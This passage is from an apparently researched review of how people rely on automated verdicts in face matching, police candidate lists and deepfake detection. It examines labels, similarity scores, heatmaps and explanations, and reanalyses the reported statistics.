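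Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that early success can lead people to over-rely on software that later deteriorates, and that a simple notice can prevent this. This is plausible, but each group had only 20 people, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. The 16-point fall on hard pairs is much stronger evidence.

### Less time to look

Hua and colleagues made the task harder by showing each pair of faces for only two, five or ten seconds. The pair disappeared before participants gave either of their answers. The labels were right on 92.3% of pairs, and participants knew this. The table's accuracies before the label follow from the averages that the researchers report.

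| Time to look | Accuracy before the label | Accuracy after the label | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Labels helped most when people had the least time. People changed about 20% more answers when they had two seconds rather than ten, but they had also made about 15% more initial errors, so correct labels contradicted them more often. Those extra errors can explain most of the extra switching without people being more willing to follow the software. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier test, showed the same pattern, but the effect was not reliable.

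Time pressure did not reliably make people accept more wrong labels. On mislabeled pairs, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with two seconds of viewing, 45% with five and 31% with ten. Only two pairs were mislabeled at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants were much more likely to switch to the label's answer when they were unsure of their first one. Those who had been guessing switched on 30% of pairs when the label was right and on 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been certain switched on 6.7% of pairs in either case. Their confidence therefore gave them little help in telling a correct label from a wrong one.

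### Too much trust or too little

People can trust algorithms too little as well as too much. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) sorted each decision by whether the label was right and whether the participant followed it. Their 86 lay participants judged 40 pairs of faces with labels beside them; 37 of the labels were right and three were wrong. Participants rejected correct labels in 5.58% of all decisions and accepted wrong ones in 2.12%, so by this count under-reliance caused more than twice as many errors as over-reliance.

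Participants rejected about 6% of the correct labels but accepted about 28% of the wrong ones. An organisation that wants the fewest errors overall would want them to follow the software more. If it employs them to catch the software's mistakes, the wrong labels they accepted are the greater concern.

Even that figure overstates how often labels misled people. In another part of the experiment, the same participants answered before seeing any label, and the researchers rotated the face pairs so that the two parts were comparable. On pairs that the software got wrong, 26% of these unaided answers were also wrong. People would therefore have made most of the apparent over-reliance errors without the label. Kokje and colleagues' study of design factors reports gaps of 19 and 29 points between correctly and wrongly labeled pairs. These gaps also overstate the label's effect, because the software's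 errors fall on pairs that people find difficult too.

In the part where people answered first, they saw a label only if it contradicted their answer. They switched 59% of the time when the software was right and 16% when it was wrong, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. Hua and colleagues' participants were much less able to do this. Their task was harder, with 65% of first answers correct compared with about 88% here, and they could not look at the faces again after seeing the label. People seem best able to resist a wrong label when they can see the right answer for themselves.

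### How a rising average can hide missed errors

An accurate algorithm gives people many more chances to correct their own mistakes than to correct the algorithm's. Hua and colleagues' participants gained 11 correct answers from the labels for every one they lost, so their average rose by almost 14 points. The losses all came from the 774 judgments where the label was wrong, the only ones where a human reviewer could have improved on the software.

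The first of Carragher and Hancock's experiments shows the same thing for pairs of different people, which correspond to impostors. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on the 41 in 42 pairs with a correct label and fell by 14.8 points on the 1 in 42 with a wrong label. On average, it rose by about 2.7 points. A better algorithm would produce fewer wrong labels, so the fall would barely affect the average even if reviewers missed the same share of the algorithm's errors.

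Reviewers can also catch some of those errors more easily than others. Barragan and colleagues point out that software often misses a true match because of a poor image, a mask or an injury, which a person may notice and allow for. An impostor whom the software wrongly accepts is more likely to be a lookalike who also fools people, but the impostors who fool software and those who fool people only partly overlap. Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between human accuracy and the network's scores for same-person pairs, but only −0.27 for different-person pairs. Some impostors who nearly fool the software are therefore easy for people to spot.

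Impostors are also rare at a border. According to Carragher and Hancock, the European border agency Frontex requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor and a gate only just meets both limits, then out of a million travellers it accepts one impostor and about 949,000 genuine travellers. It rejects the other 999 impostors and almost 50,000 genuine travellers.

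An officer watching the accepted travellers would almost never see a wrong "same" label. Among the rejected travellers, about 98% of the "different" labels would be wrong, so an officer who checked them would usually be right to overrule the gate. But an officer used to overruling the gate may under-rely on it and admit an impostor it had correctly rejected. In Kokje and colleagues' study of design factors, lay participants leaned clearly towards answering "same" when only 5% or 10% of pairs showed different people, although nobody had told them how rare such pairs were.

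## Whether similarity scores and ranked lists help or mislead

An officer who sees only a label doesn't know how close the score was to the cut-off, where software is most likely to be wrong. With the score, the officer could examine cases near the cut-off more carefully and accept the label on the rest. Mueller and colleagues add a theoretical reason for showing the score. In the best-performing models of joint decisions, the person receives the machine's evidence directly.

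### How much a label leaves out

Suppose that a program's scores follow two bell curves like those behind d′, with a mean of 0 for different-person pairs and 4 for same-person pairs, and that the cut-off is 2. About 97.7% of same-person pairs and 2.3% of different-person pairs then get the label "same". The label is about 43 times as probable for a same-person pair as for a different-person pair, and this figure is its likelihood ratio. An exact score s has its own likelihood ratio, which is the height of one curve at s divided by the height of the other:

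likelihood ratio = e^(4(s − 2))

| Score | Label | Likelihood ratio of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | "same" | 1.5 |
| 3 | "same" | 55 |
| 4 | "same" | about 3,000 |

A score of 2.1 is hardly evidence, so the officer should rely on their own comparison of the faces, but a score of 4 outweighs almost any impression they could form that way. To use scores like this, the officer has to know where the cut-off lies and how quickly the evidence strengthens as scores move away from it in either direction. Both vary between products.

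### Scores and labels from software that made no errors

Mueller and colleagues tested the idea on 110 lay participants in London. The test used 160 pairs of male faces with roughly the city's ethnic mix, and only 16 pairs showed different people. The software classified all 160 correctly. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs would be different people and that the software had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. They rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first without help and then with the software's output. For 54 participants, that output was only a score between 0 and 1, with the cut-off at 0.5, while the other 56 saw only a label.

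Scores and labels improved sensitivity (d′) by about the same amount. Seeing the output explained 60% of the variation in d′ that the rest of the analysis left unexplained (a partial eta squared of .60), while the choice between score and label explained almost none. For the criterion, that choice explained 8% of such variation. People who saw labels answered "same" more readily, so they made more errors on the different-person pairs.

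Much the same difference appeared even in the answers people gave before they saw the output. Mueller and colleagues think the label group learned from a long run of "same" labels to expect a match. In that group, the criterion for unaided answers fell quickly and then levelled off, while in the score group it fell slowly. This explanation is reasonable, but the groups took part in separate experiments, one after the other, so they may have differed from the start.

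In a third experiment, which served as a baseline, another 111 lay participants rated how similar the faces in each pair looked and then judged the pairs without any software. They leaned towards "same" 0.36 standard deviations more than the score group did in its unaided answers, but did not differ reliably from the label group. The evidence that scores reduced the leaning towards "same" is therefore stronger than the evidence that labels increased it.

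Scores also affected confidence. The researchers measured each change of answer as a share of the room left on the scale, so a move from 4 to 5 counted as half of the possible move to 6. In the score group, higher scores moved people's answers further towards "definitely same", with correlations of .68 for same-person pairs and .63 for different-person pairs. In the label group the correlations were close to zero, and people's confidence rose as much for pairs that barely reached the cut-off as for pairs that easily passed it. Mueller and colleagues call this overconfidence and recommend always showing users the score.

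But every label in the experiment was correct, so the extra confidence was never misplaced and the score group's caution never helped them catch an error. The results show that people can read a score sensibly, but not whether this helps them notice when the software is wrong.

Nobody in either group reached 100%, although they could have done so by copying the software. One possible reason is that people and software judge similarity differently. The third group's similarity ratings correlated only moderately with the software's scores, at .54 for same-person pairs. Distrust does not seem to explain the shortfall, since general trust in AI was unrelated to improvement in the label group, unlike in the earlier experiment that asked 160 people whether they trusted the software. People who were better at the task unaided achieved a larger share of the improvement available to them.

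### A score beside a wrong label

In the third experiment of their study of design factors, Kokje and colleagues had 75 lay participants judge 160 pairs, half with only a label and half with a label plus a similarity percentage. Six of the 80 labels in each half were wrong.

The percentages raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and the whole gain came from correctly labeled pairs. On those pairs, the odds of a right answer were about a third higher with a percentage than without. On wrongly labeled pairs, the odds were about a quarter lower, though that difference could be due to chance. People were more certain of their answers when they saw percentages, whether or not the label was right.

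This result counts against the idea that scores expose errors, because most of the wrong labels did have scores near the cut-off. The scale may have been part of the problem. The software's cut-off was 60% similarity, so it labelled a pair that was "55% similar" as "different". A participant who didn't know the cut-off could hardly tell that this was a close call.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score shown alone makes people weigh the evidence, while a score beside a label makes the label more convincing. That would reconcile their findings with those of Mueller and colleagues. But the two studies also differed in the faces they used, in how many pairs showed different people and in whether the software made errors, so the explanation is still a guess.

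In *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, Ng (2024) tested scores shown with many more wrong labels. The scores measured dissimilarity, so a higher number meant the faces were less alike. Each of the 36 lay participants judged one set of face pairs with labels and scores and another with labels alone, and rated how much they trusted each label.

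| Same-person pairs | Label and score | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the label was right | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy when the label was wrong | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Trust when the label was right | 67 out of 100 | 70 out of 100 |
| Trust when the label was wrong | 46 out of 100 | 46 out of 100 |

The scores made no reliable difference to accuracy or trust. They had little chance to, because Ng put the wrong labels, which all read "different", on the same-person pairs with the highest dissimilarity scores, so the scores seemed to confirm the errors. As in earlier experiments, part of the gap of nearly 30 points between right and wrong labels probably arose because the wrongly labelled pairs were harder. The analysis left out the few different-person pairs, so we can't tell from it whether scores help people catch impostors.

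In a smaller pilot study, Ng gave scores without labels to some of 32 students and no help to the rest. Students with scores judged about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with about 68% for those without. The thesis reports a reliable loss of sensitivity, but the statistical test appears to count every student twice. With each student counted once, the difference could easily be due to chance. The software gave a different-person pair a higher dissimilarity score than a same-person pair only 74% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9. The unaided students' average accuracies give about the same value, so the software was no better at the task than they were.

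### Faces chosen because they look alike

Candidate lists often give a rank and a score for each face. In an example from slides by Grother, a search returns eight faces with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. With a cut-off of 3.0, the reviewer would not see the second face, even though it scored almost as high as the first. If the list showed all eight faces with ranks but no scores, the reviewer could not tell that the first two scored nearly the same and the third scored much lower.

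A close resemblance is weaker evidence of identity in a ranked list than at a passport desk. Few strangers look very much like a given traveller, so a close resemblance to the passport photograph is good evidence. A database search, however, picks out the most similar faces, which can include those few strangers. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* that the Italian police system searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. If software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers, a search of 10 million images would produce about 100 false matches, and at one in a million it would still produce about ten. A reviewer is therefore likely to see striking lookalikes whether or not the right person is on the list.

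The strangers with the highest scores are also the hardest for people to reject. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces without any software output. Nine of each volunteer's 12 pairs were different people whom a commercial algorithm would match at some cut-off in use. The researchers sorted these pairs by how rarely two strangers score so high:

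| How often strangers score this high | Wrongly accepted by volunteers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 |

The percentages come from only three pairs per row for each of four algorithms, and all the photographs were good portraits. Still, the rise from the first row to the last is large, so when a stranger gets a very high score, a reviewer is also more likely to mistake the two faces for the same person, even without seeing the score. A reviewer's agreement with the software is therefore weaker evidence of a match than it seems.

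A stricter cut-off still prevents far more errors than it adds. In a million comparisons of strangers, a cut-off that lets through one in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false matches, and at the volunteers' rates reviewers would accept roughly 90 of them. A cut-off that lets through one in 100,000 would produce about ten, and reviewers would accept about two. Edakoth and colleagues also found that, in the highest range of scores, volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from one algorithm as from another, although the algorithms were about equally accurate.

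A long list gives the reviewer many chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer had an 8.5% chance of wrongly accepting each lookalike, independently of the others, they would accept at least one on 51% of eight-face lists and 99% of 50-face lists. Real decisions are not independent, because people compare the candidates with one another and usually pick one at most. Even so, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports that people searching for adult faces in lists from a passport database made errors more than half the time.

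### Three innocent candidates

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested whether a score affects which candidate people choose. They showed 149 lay participants a surveillance image of an armed robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent. Each candidate appeared beside a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84 that was unrelated to the face. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7 and then chose one of the three or "none of them".

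| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 people who chose a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The ratings followed the scores, but the choices did not. Stewart and Kukucka take the ratings as evidence of automation bias. The order of the faces could also explain the ratings, because the first candidate always had the score 98, the second 90 and the third 84, and people might rate the first face they see higher than later ones even without scores. The faces appeared in random order, so the pattern doesn't come from one candidate who happened to look more like the robber. But nobody did the task without scores or with the scores in a different order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of order.

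Even if the scores raised the ratings, they may not have changed how participants saw the faces. Participants were told that a higher score meant the algorithm had computed a closer match. Some may have factored this in when they rated similarity, then relied on their own impression when they had to accuse someone.

Scores may still influence choices, even though the choices split evenly. With 110 people, each share has a margin of error of about nine points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Many participants may also have paid little attention to the scores. In a final check, they had to pick out the true statements from six about the candidates, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes.

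More worryingly, 74% of participants chose somebody, although all three candidates were innocent. In a properly run eyewitness lineup, the police place one suspect among people they know to be innocent, so they can tell when a witness wrongly picks one of those people. Everyone on a candidate list is a potential suspect, so wrong choices can't be detected this way. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they had already died, so that picking one of them would reveal a reviewer's error.

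### Percentages on a list of 50

Naser and colleagues used much longer lists, modelled on those of the Italian police. In each of ten trials, their 180 lay participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it among 50 candidates. The face was missing from five of the lists. Participants could open any candidate next to the original face, but the task still depended partly on memory, unlike ordinary face matching.

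The participants were split into three equal groups. Those who saw no percentages gave the right answer on about 64% of lists, compared with about 58% for those who saw them and 59% for those who saw them with advice to ignore them. Italian officers sometimes receive the same advice. The differences between the groups could be due to chance.

The percentages may have done more harm when candidates appeared one at a time. On lists that did not contain the right face, people using this layout picked someone 24% of the time without percentages, 44% with them and 52% when told to ignore them. Each figure comes from only 20 people, and the difference in the percentages' effect between layouts fell just short of statistical significance. People told to ignore the percentages here also opened far more side-by-side comparisons than those who saw none (about 47 against 27), but there was no sign that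 this made them more accurate.

The layout had a clearer effect. When the right face was missing, people picked someone from 28% of lists shown as a grid, compared with 41% when they saw four faces at a time and 40% when they saw one at a time, although the difference between the grid and one at a time was only marginal. This goes against Stewart and Kukucka's advice, based on research with eyewitnesses, to show candidates one at a time.

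They also argue that the most cautious system would hide the scores and shuffle the candidates, partly because fingerprint examiners have favored whichever print was at the top of a shuffled list. Reviewers would then judge only the faces, but they would lose a useful clue. If even the best score is low, the right person may well be missing from the list, although a blurred photograph can also lower the scores.

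## What deepfake detector verdicts do to judgments of authenticity

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment on deepfake detectors as advisers, and one of the earliest. Across two studies, 15,016 lay people judged videos on a public website. In the first study, 5,524 people chose which of two videos was fake, without help. The 9,492 people in the second study saw a detector's prediction.

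Researchers recruited 304 participants to watch ten-second clips of unknown actors. Half of the clips were fake. After each clip, participants moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was or wasn't a deepfake. They then saw a detector's estimate of the probability that the clip was fake and could move the slider again. The detector was right on 80% of the 50 clips. Participants were right 66% of the time before they saw its prediction and 73% afterwards, so they would have done better to copy it. But the average of everyone's revised answers to each clip was more accurate than both the detector and the average of the unaided answers.

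The prediction is a more likely cause of the gain than second thoughts, because people typically spent 22 seconds on their first answer and only three on the revision. Second thoughts could still explain part of the gain, since the study had no group that revised its answers without seeing a prediction.

Groh and colleagues also scored answers by confidence, so an answer given with 82% confidence scored 0.82 if right and 0.18 if wrong. By this measure, answers became 10.4% more accurate on the 40 clips that the detector got right and 2.7% less accurate on the other ten. The loss looks small partly because the detector was clearly wrong on only about three of those ten clips. It had rated the other seven or so as equally likely to be real or fake.

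One of the detector's errors was on a very blurry deepfake. The detector gave it a 28% probability of being fake, and participants' answers became 18% less accurate. They may have deferred to the detector because manipulation is so hard to see in a poor-quality video.

More confident errors also misled many people. Participants saw deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which the detector gave only a 2% and an 8% probability of being fake. The share who recognised the video as fake fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin. At least about four in ten of those who had been right about Kim gave up their correct answer, even though they had more to go on than the picture, such as whether Kim would be speaking English.

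The detector, which won a contest that ended in 2020, is now dated. Even then, it was right on only 65% of the contest's 4,000 test videos. It was trained on face swaps, which may be why it failed on the fakes of the two leaders, which altered lip movements instead. Later work suggests that detectors still give misleading scores on unfamiliar fakes. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested three detectors on fakes from many generators. The worse a detector was at recognising a generator's fakes, the less reliable its scores were as probabilities.

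### Verdicts that were wrong half the time

Three clear errors in 50 clips are too few to measure how strongly a wrong verdict sways people. Two newer experiments used invented verdicts, half of which were wrong.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 lay participants whether each of 80 faces showed a real person or was synthetic (generated by AI). Each face came with a prediction, "real" or "synthetic". Some participants read that the predictions came from an AI, and others that they came from humans. As in Howard and colleagues' face matching experiment, each face appeared with a correct prediction for some participants and a wrong one for others.

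Participants classified 76% of the faces correctly when the prediction was right and 57% when it was wrong. As in that experiment, the supposed source of the prediction made no reliable difference. On average, people agreed with predictions attributed to the AI on 48.4 of the 80 faces and with those attributed to humans on 46.9.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions but only 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. However, unaided people in the paper were right on 67% of faces, and at that accuracy someone who ignored the guidance would still agree with about 27 correct predictions and 13 wrong ones. The guidance added about four agreements in each case, so it swayed people about equally whether it was right or wrong.

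The same reasoning can check what participants said about their use of the guidance. Anyone who ignores guidance that is right half the time will agree with it on about 40 of 80 faces, however good they are at the task. Participants who said they had not used the guidance agreed with it on 43.5 faces, so it probably influenced them a little too. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on only 49.7.

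The paper reports a negative criterion and interprets it as a leaning towards "real". But it counts a correct answer under correct guidance as a hit and a wrong answer under wrong guidance as a false alarm, so its criterion measures a leaning towards agreeing with the guidance. Grouping the answers by the word that participants saw, and treating real and synthetic faces alike, gives:

With the prediction "synthetic": d′ = 0.70 + 0.17 = 0.87 and c = −½ (0.70 − 0.17) ≈ −0.26

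With the prediction "real": d′ = 0.17 + 0.70 = 0.87 and c = −½ (0.17 − 0.70) ≈ +0.26

The criterion differed by about 0.53 between the two predictions, more than twice the 0.22 in Howard and colleagues' experiment. Participants were also worse at this task, with a d′ of 0.87 compared with about 1.3. This fits the idea that people rely more on a label when the picture is less informative, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

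People with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones if they believed the guidance came from an AI. There was no such link among those with human guidance, and Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be especially able to bias people. A reliable result in one group and an unreliable one in the other give only limited support for that conclusion, especially as the two groups followed the guidance about equally.

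### A detector that often raises false alarms

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, examined whether people follow a detector less when told that it often mistakes real images for fakes. They recruited 400 lay participants, and 390 gave usable answers. Each person judged 32 faces with one detector's labels and 32 with another's. The researchers told participants that one detector had a false positive rate of 3%, meaning that it calls 3% of real images synthetic, and that the other had a rate of 30%. Neither detector existed, and half of the labels attributed to each were wrong. Half of the participants first read about two kinds of harm from deepfakes, including fake kidnappings.

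| Participants | Stated false positive rate | "Real" labels followed | "Synthetic" labels followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not read about harms | 3% | 67% | 59% |
| | 30% | 74% | 53% |
| Had read about harms | 3% | 70% | 57% |
| | 30% | 72% | 63% |

Among participants who had not read about harms, the labels had about as much influence with the 30% detector as with the 3% detector. With the 3% detector, these participants answered "real" for 67% of faces labelled "real" and 41% of those labelled "synthetic", a difference of 26 points. With the 30% detector, they answered "real" more often under both labels, at 74% and 47%, a difference of 27 points.

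It makes sense to doubt a "synthetic" label from a detector that raises many false alarms, but it is harder to justify trusting its "real" labels more. Suppose both detectors miss 10% of fakes. The detector with few false alarms labels 97% of real images "real", so that label is 9.7 times as probable for a real image as for a fake. For the detector with many false alarms, it is only 7 times as probable (70% against 10%). Trusting the second detector's "real" labels more would be reasonable only if it missed fewer fakes. Zhou and colleagues think participants may have assumed it did, because they weren't told the miss rate.

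Participants who had read about harms followed "synthetic" labels more when the detector supposedly raised more false alarms. The paper's explanation is that people who see a high risk prefer a detector that errs on the side of caution. That explanation has little support, because participants who had read about harms did not rate the risk any higher than the others did (an average of 4.78 against 4.90 on a seven-point scale).

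In every condition, people followed "real" labels more often than "synthetic" ones. Zhou and colleagues link this to distrust of the detectors, which participants rated below the middle of the trust scale on average. A simpler possibility is that people start out believing most pictures are real, so they would agree with "real" labels more often even if they trusted both labels equally. Groh and colleagues' recruited participants, for example, called 57% of clips real and 38% fake before seeing any prediction. Zhou and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no group without labels.

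A related result comes from lie detection, where software accuses a person of lying rather than labeling a picture fake. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw verdicts from a model with 90% accuracy were only 76% accurate themselves. As the title indicates, they wrongly rejected some of the model's accusations.

### Correct verdicts that people reject

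People who can barely tell fake images from real ones don't necessarily follow an accurate detector's verdicts, even though they have the most to gain from them. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022), lay participants judged 18 faces alone and then 18 with a detector's help. Unaided, they recognised 66% of the real faces and 52% of the synthetic ones. Some groups then saw labels from real detectors, which were right about 50% or 60% of the time, and others saw labels the researchers had made up to be right 10% or 90% of the time.

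| Share of labels that were right | People's accuracy with the labels | Answers that agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.6% | 47.6% |
| about 50% | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| about 60% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 63.2% | 62.8% |

Even with the best labels, which were 90% accurate, people misjudged almost 37% of faces. Accepting wrong labels can explain at most 10 percentage points of that, so people rejected a correct label on at least about 27% of faces. Telling them how accurate the labels were raised their own accuracy only from about 63% to 65%.

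Boyd and colleagues infer from the rising agreement with the labels that people sense how good a detector is without being told. Part of the rise would occur even if everyone ignored the labels. A person who is right on 56% of faces will agree by chance with 45% of labels that are nearly always wrong and 55% of labels that are nearly always right. The observed rise, from 48% to 63%, is larger, so participants probably followed accurate labels more readily, though each of these groups had only about 50 people.

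### Advice from ChatGPT, students and linguists

Whether advice came from an AI or from people made no difference in the Lancaster experiment, but it made a large difference in an Osaka University experiment on text. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) gave 87 students 30 Japanese news articles. Humans wrote ten, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote ten, and the other ten began with human writing and ended with GPT-2's. Students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw another estimate, and could then revise their own. The other estimate came from ChatGPT for some students and from a fellow participant for the rest.

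Numerical answers allow a direct measure of reliance, the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who first estimates 40, sees advice of 80 and revises the estimate to 60 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.59 for ChatGPT's advice and 0.33 for fellow students' advice, although the two were almost equally accurate, averaging 72.1% and 71.9%. Accuracy here is 100% minus an estimate's distance from the truth. Students' accuracy rose by about three points with ChatGPT's advice and by a little over one point with fellow students' advice.

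In 2025, Fu and Hanaki repeated the ChatGPT condition with new students and gave others advice from university linguists. Students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.51 and the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, though the linguists' estimates averaged only 69.2%. The linguists weren't paid for accuracy, so this isn't a fair test of their skill, but the students didn't know that. The students apparently relied on the source's reputation and couldn't tell how good its estimates were.

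The results may differ from Lancaster's because the human advisers were different. Osaka students knew their peers were no better informed than they were, whereas the Lancaster participants read only that the predictions came from humans. The tasks also differed, since estimating a percentage lets a person move partway towards the advice.

Fewer studies have tested voices. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 30 publications from before 2024, and only one used audio alone. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 listeners correctly identified 71% of fake recordings and 64% of genuine ones, while a detector was right on 94.5%. Listeners in a comparable study from 2021 had recognised 73% of each. Their ability to tell fake from genuine, measured as d′, was 1.2, compared with about 0.9 in the newer study, whose listeners also leaned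 slightly towards answering "fake" when the earlier group had not. A good detector could help such listeners, but the newer study did not measure what they do with its advice.

### Heatmaps and exaggerated artifacts

A detector can also show people where it found signs of manipulation. This informs viewers if it helps them accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones, but only persuades them if it makes them more likely to accept correct and wrong verdicts alike.

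Boyd and colleagues tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the detector's decision. Some participants saw only a label, some only a heatmap and some both. Labels alone raised accuracy from 56% to 59%, or to 61% with the better detectors. With a heatmap, accuracy stayed at about 56%, with or without a label. Yet people who saw both generally agreed with the label more often than those who saw only the label.

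These heatmaps therefore seem to have made people more likely to agree with the detectors without helping them judge authenticity. The detectors were right only 50% to 60% of the time, so extra agreement could hardly have improved accuracy. The same heatmaps might have helped if they had accompanied a better detector's labels. Each heatmap was also a ten-second animation that blended the maps of ten networks, which must have been hard to read. But part of the problem applies to such heatmaps in general. A red patch over an eye shows that the eye influenced the detector's output, but not what is wrong with the eye, and red patches also appear when a detector labels an image authentic.

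A heatmap can also misidentify the regions that affected the detector's score. Biswas tested for this by altering regions of the image and measuring how the score changed. Heatmaps were more faithful for generators whose fakes the detector recognised well, with a correlation of 0.94, and least faithful for the fakes on which the detector was weakest. A viewer who inspects the highlighted region before accepting a verdict would therefore be checking the wrong place in the cases where a check matters most.

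Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, changed the video itself instead of adding a map. Their software locates artifacts, the small visible flaws that manipulation leaves behind, and exaggerates the motion around them until the face ripples and warps. They trained it partly on flaws that people had marked, so it favours those a viewer can see.

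Lay participants caught 73% of unaltered fakes when half of the videos were fake and 55% when only a fifth were. A separate group that saw the exaggerated versions caught 95% in both cases. All participants learned after each video whether they had been right, so those who saw the exaggerated versions could quickly work out that a warped face meant a fake.

In another experiment, people judged a video, saw either a text verdict or the exaggerated version, and then returned to the original video to revise their answer. The two outputs worked equally well for easy fakes. For harder ones, the exaggerated version led to higher accuracy and confidence. It made people change their answers more often, but not by a larger amount. With this help, their accuracy still reached only 64%, although the verdict was always right. People who were more confident in their first answers were less likely to revise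 them, whether or not they were better at the task.

The researchers exaggerated distortions only in deepfakes and left authentic videos unchanged, so the experiments can't show what happens when the software is wrong. If it mistook an authentic video for a fake, it would presumably make the face ripple too. That could be worse than a wrong text verdict, because viewers would see apparent evidence of manipulation that the software had added. Josephs and colleagues warn that people could trust more convincing signals too much, and that someone could use them to discredit real videos. They add that people who get used to obvious distortions may become worse at noticing the subtle flaws in ordinary deepfakes.

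### Explanations in words

Newer detectors can generate written reasons for their verdicts, but their developers have mostly measured whether people like the reasons. In the user survey for *LayLens* (2025), 15 people each examined ten images with a detector that gives both a technical explanation and a simplified one. They preferred the simplified version 65% of the time, and 80% said they felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. The survey didn't measure whether anyone's judgments improved, and because all the images were manipulated, it couldn't test whether people would reject a verdict that wrongly called a real image fake.

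Raters for *XPlainVerse* (2026), a large collection of images with explanations, preferred detailed machine-written explanations in 62% of comparisons and human-written ones in 30%. They also rated how convincing explanations were. A convincing explanation is useful when the verdict is correct, but worse than no explanation when the verdict is wrong.

*Show, Don't TELL* (2026), which presents a detector for AI-written text, makes a different case for explanations. Some detectors have classified the US Constitution as AI-generated. The paper argues that users might forgive this if the detector explained that it recognised the text, which an AI could have memorised. They would then see the error as an odd exception, not as proof that the tool is useless. This may work for the Constitution because everyone already knows that AI did not write it. A teacher doesn't know whether AI wrote a student's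 essay, so an equally fluent explanation of why the essay looks artificial might make the teacher more likely to accept a false accusation.

To tell whether explanations inform people or only persuade them, an experimenter would have to attach explanations to both right and wrong verdicts and compare how often people accept each. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (November 2026), a study of unaided viewers, states that controlled experiments must still establish the value of detector outputs, displays of uncertainty and explanations.

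### Traces that people cannot see

A person who doubts a face matching label can look at the two photographs again and compare the ears or search for a mole. A second look at a suspected deepfake is often less helpful, because the detector may have responded to compression or to a faint pixel pattern that no viewer can see. Somoray and colleagues report that people and detectors use different features. Looking can also mislead, as in a study by Boyd and colleagues where participants judged 75% of the synthetic faces from one generator to be real, compared with 66% of the real faces.

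Wrong verdicts therefore seem harder to resist when people judge media than when they match faces. None of these experiments tested this inference by pairing wrong verdicts with both visible and invisible traces. The blurry video in Groh and colleagues' study and the large shift in the Lancaster experiment are consistent with it. In face matching, too, participants in Kokje and colleagues' study, who could look at the faces again, resisted wrong labels better than those in Hua and colleagues' study, who could not.

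People who can't check a verdict may still dismiss it. Boyd and colleagues' participants performed close to chance, yet they rejected many correct labels, and labels that were wrong 90% of the time did not measurably harm their judgments. A wrong verdict therefore seems most likely to mislead viewers when a detector passes a realistic fake as authentic, because the video also looks real to them. When a detector calls an authentic video fake, the video's natural look gives viewers a reason to doubt the verdict. A forensic examiner can also check the file's structure and history, which lay participants in these experiments could not do.

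## Anchoring, and how to tell it from sensible use of advice

Suppose a detector gives a video a 90% probability of being fake, and an examiner who sees this score raises their own estimate. The examiner may have raised it because they know that such scores are usually right. But merely having the number 90 in mind may also have raised the estimate, which psychologists call anchoring. Hiding the score would prevent anchoring, but it would also deprive the examiner of any information it provides, so it matters why the estimate rose.

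### A number from a wheel

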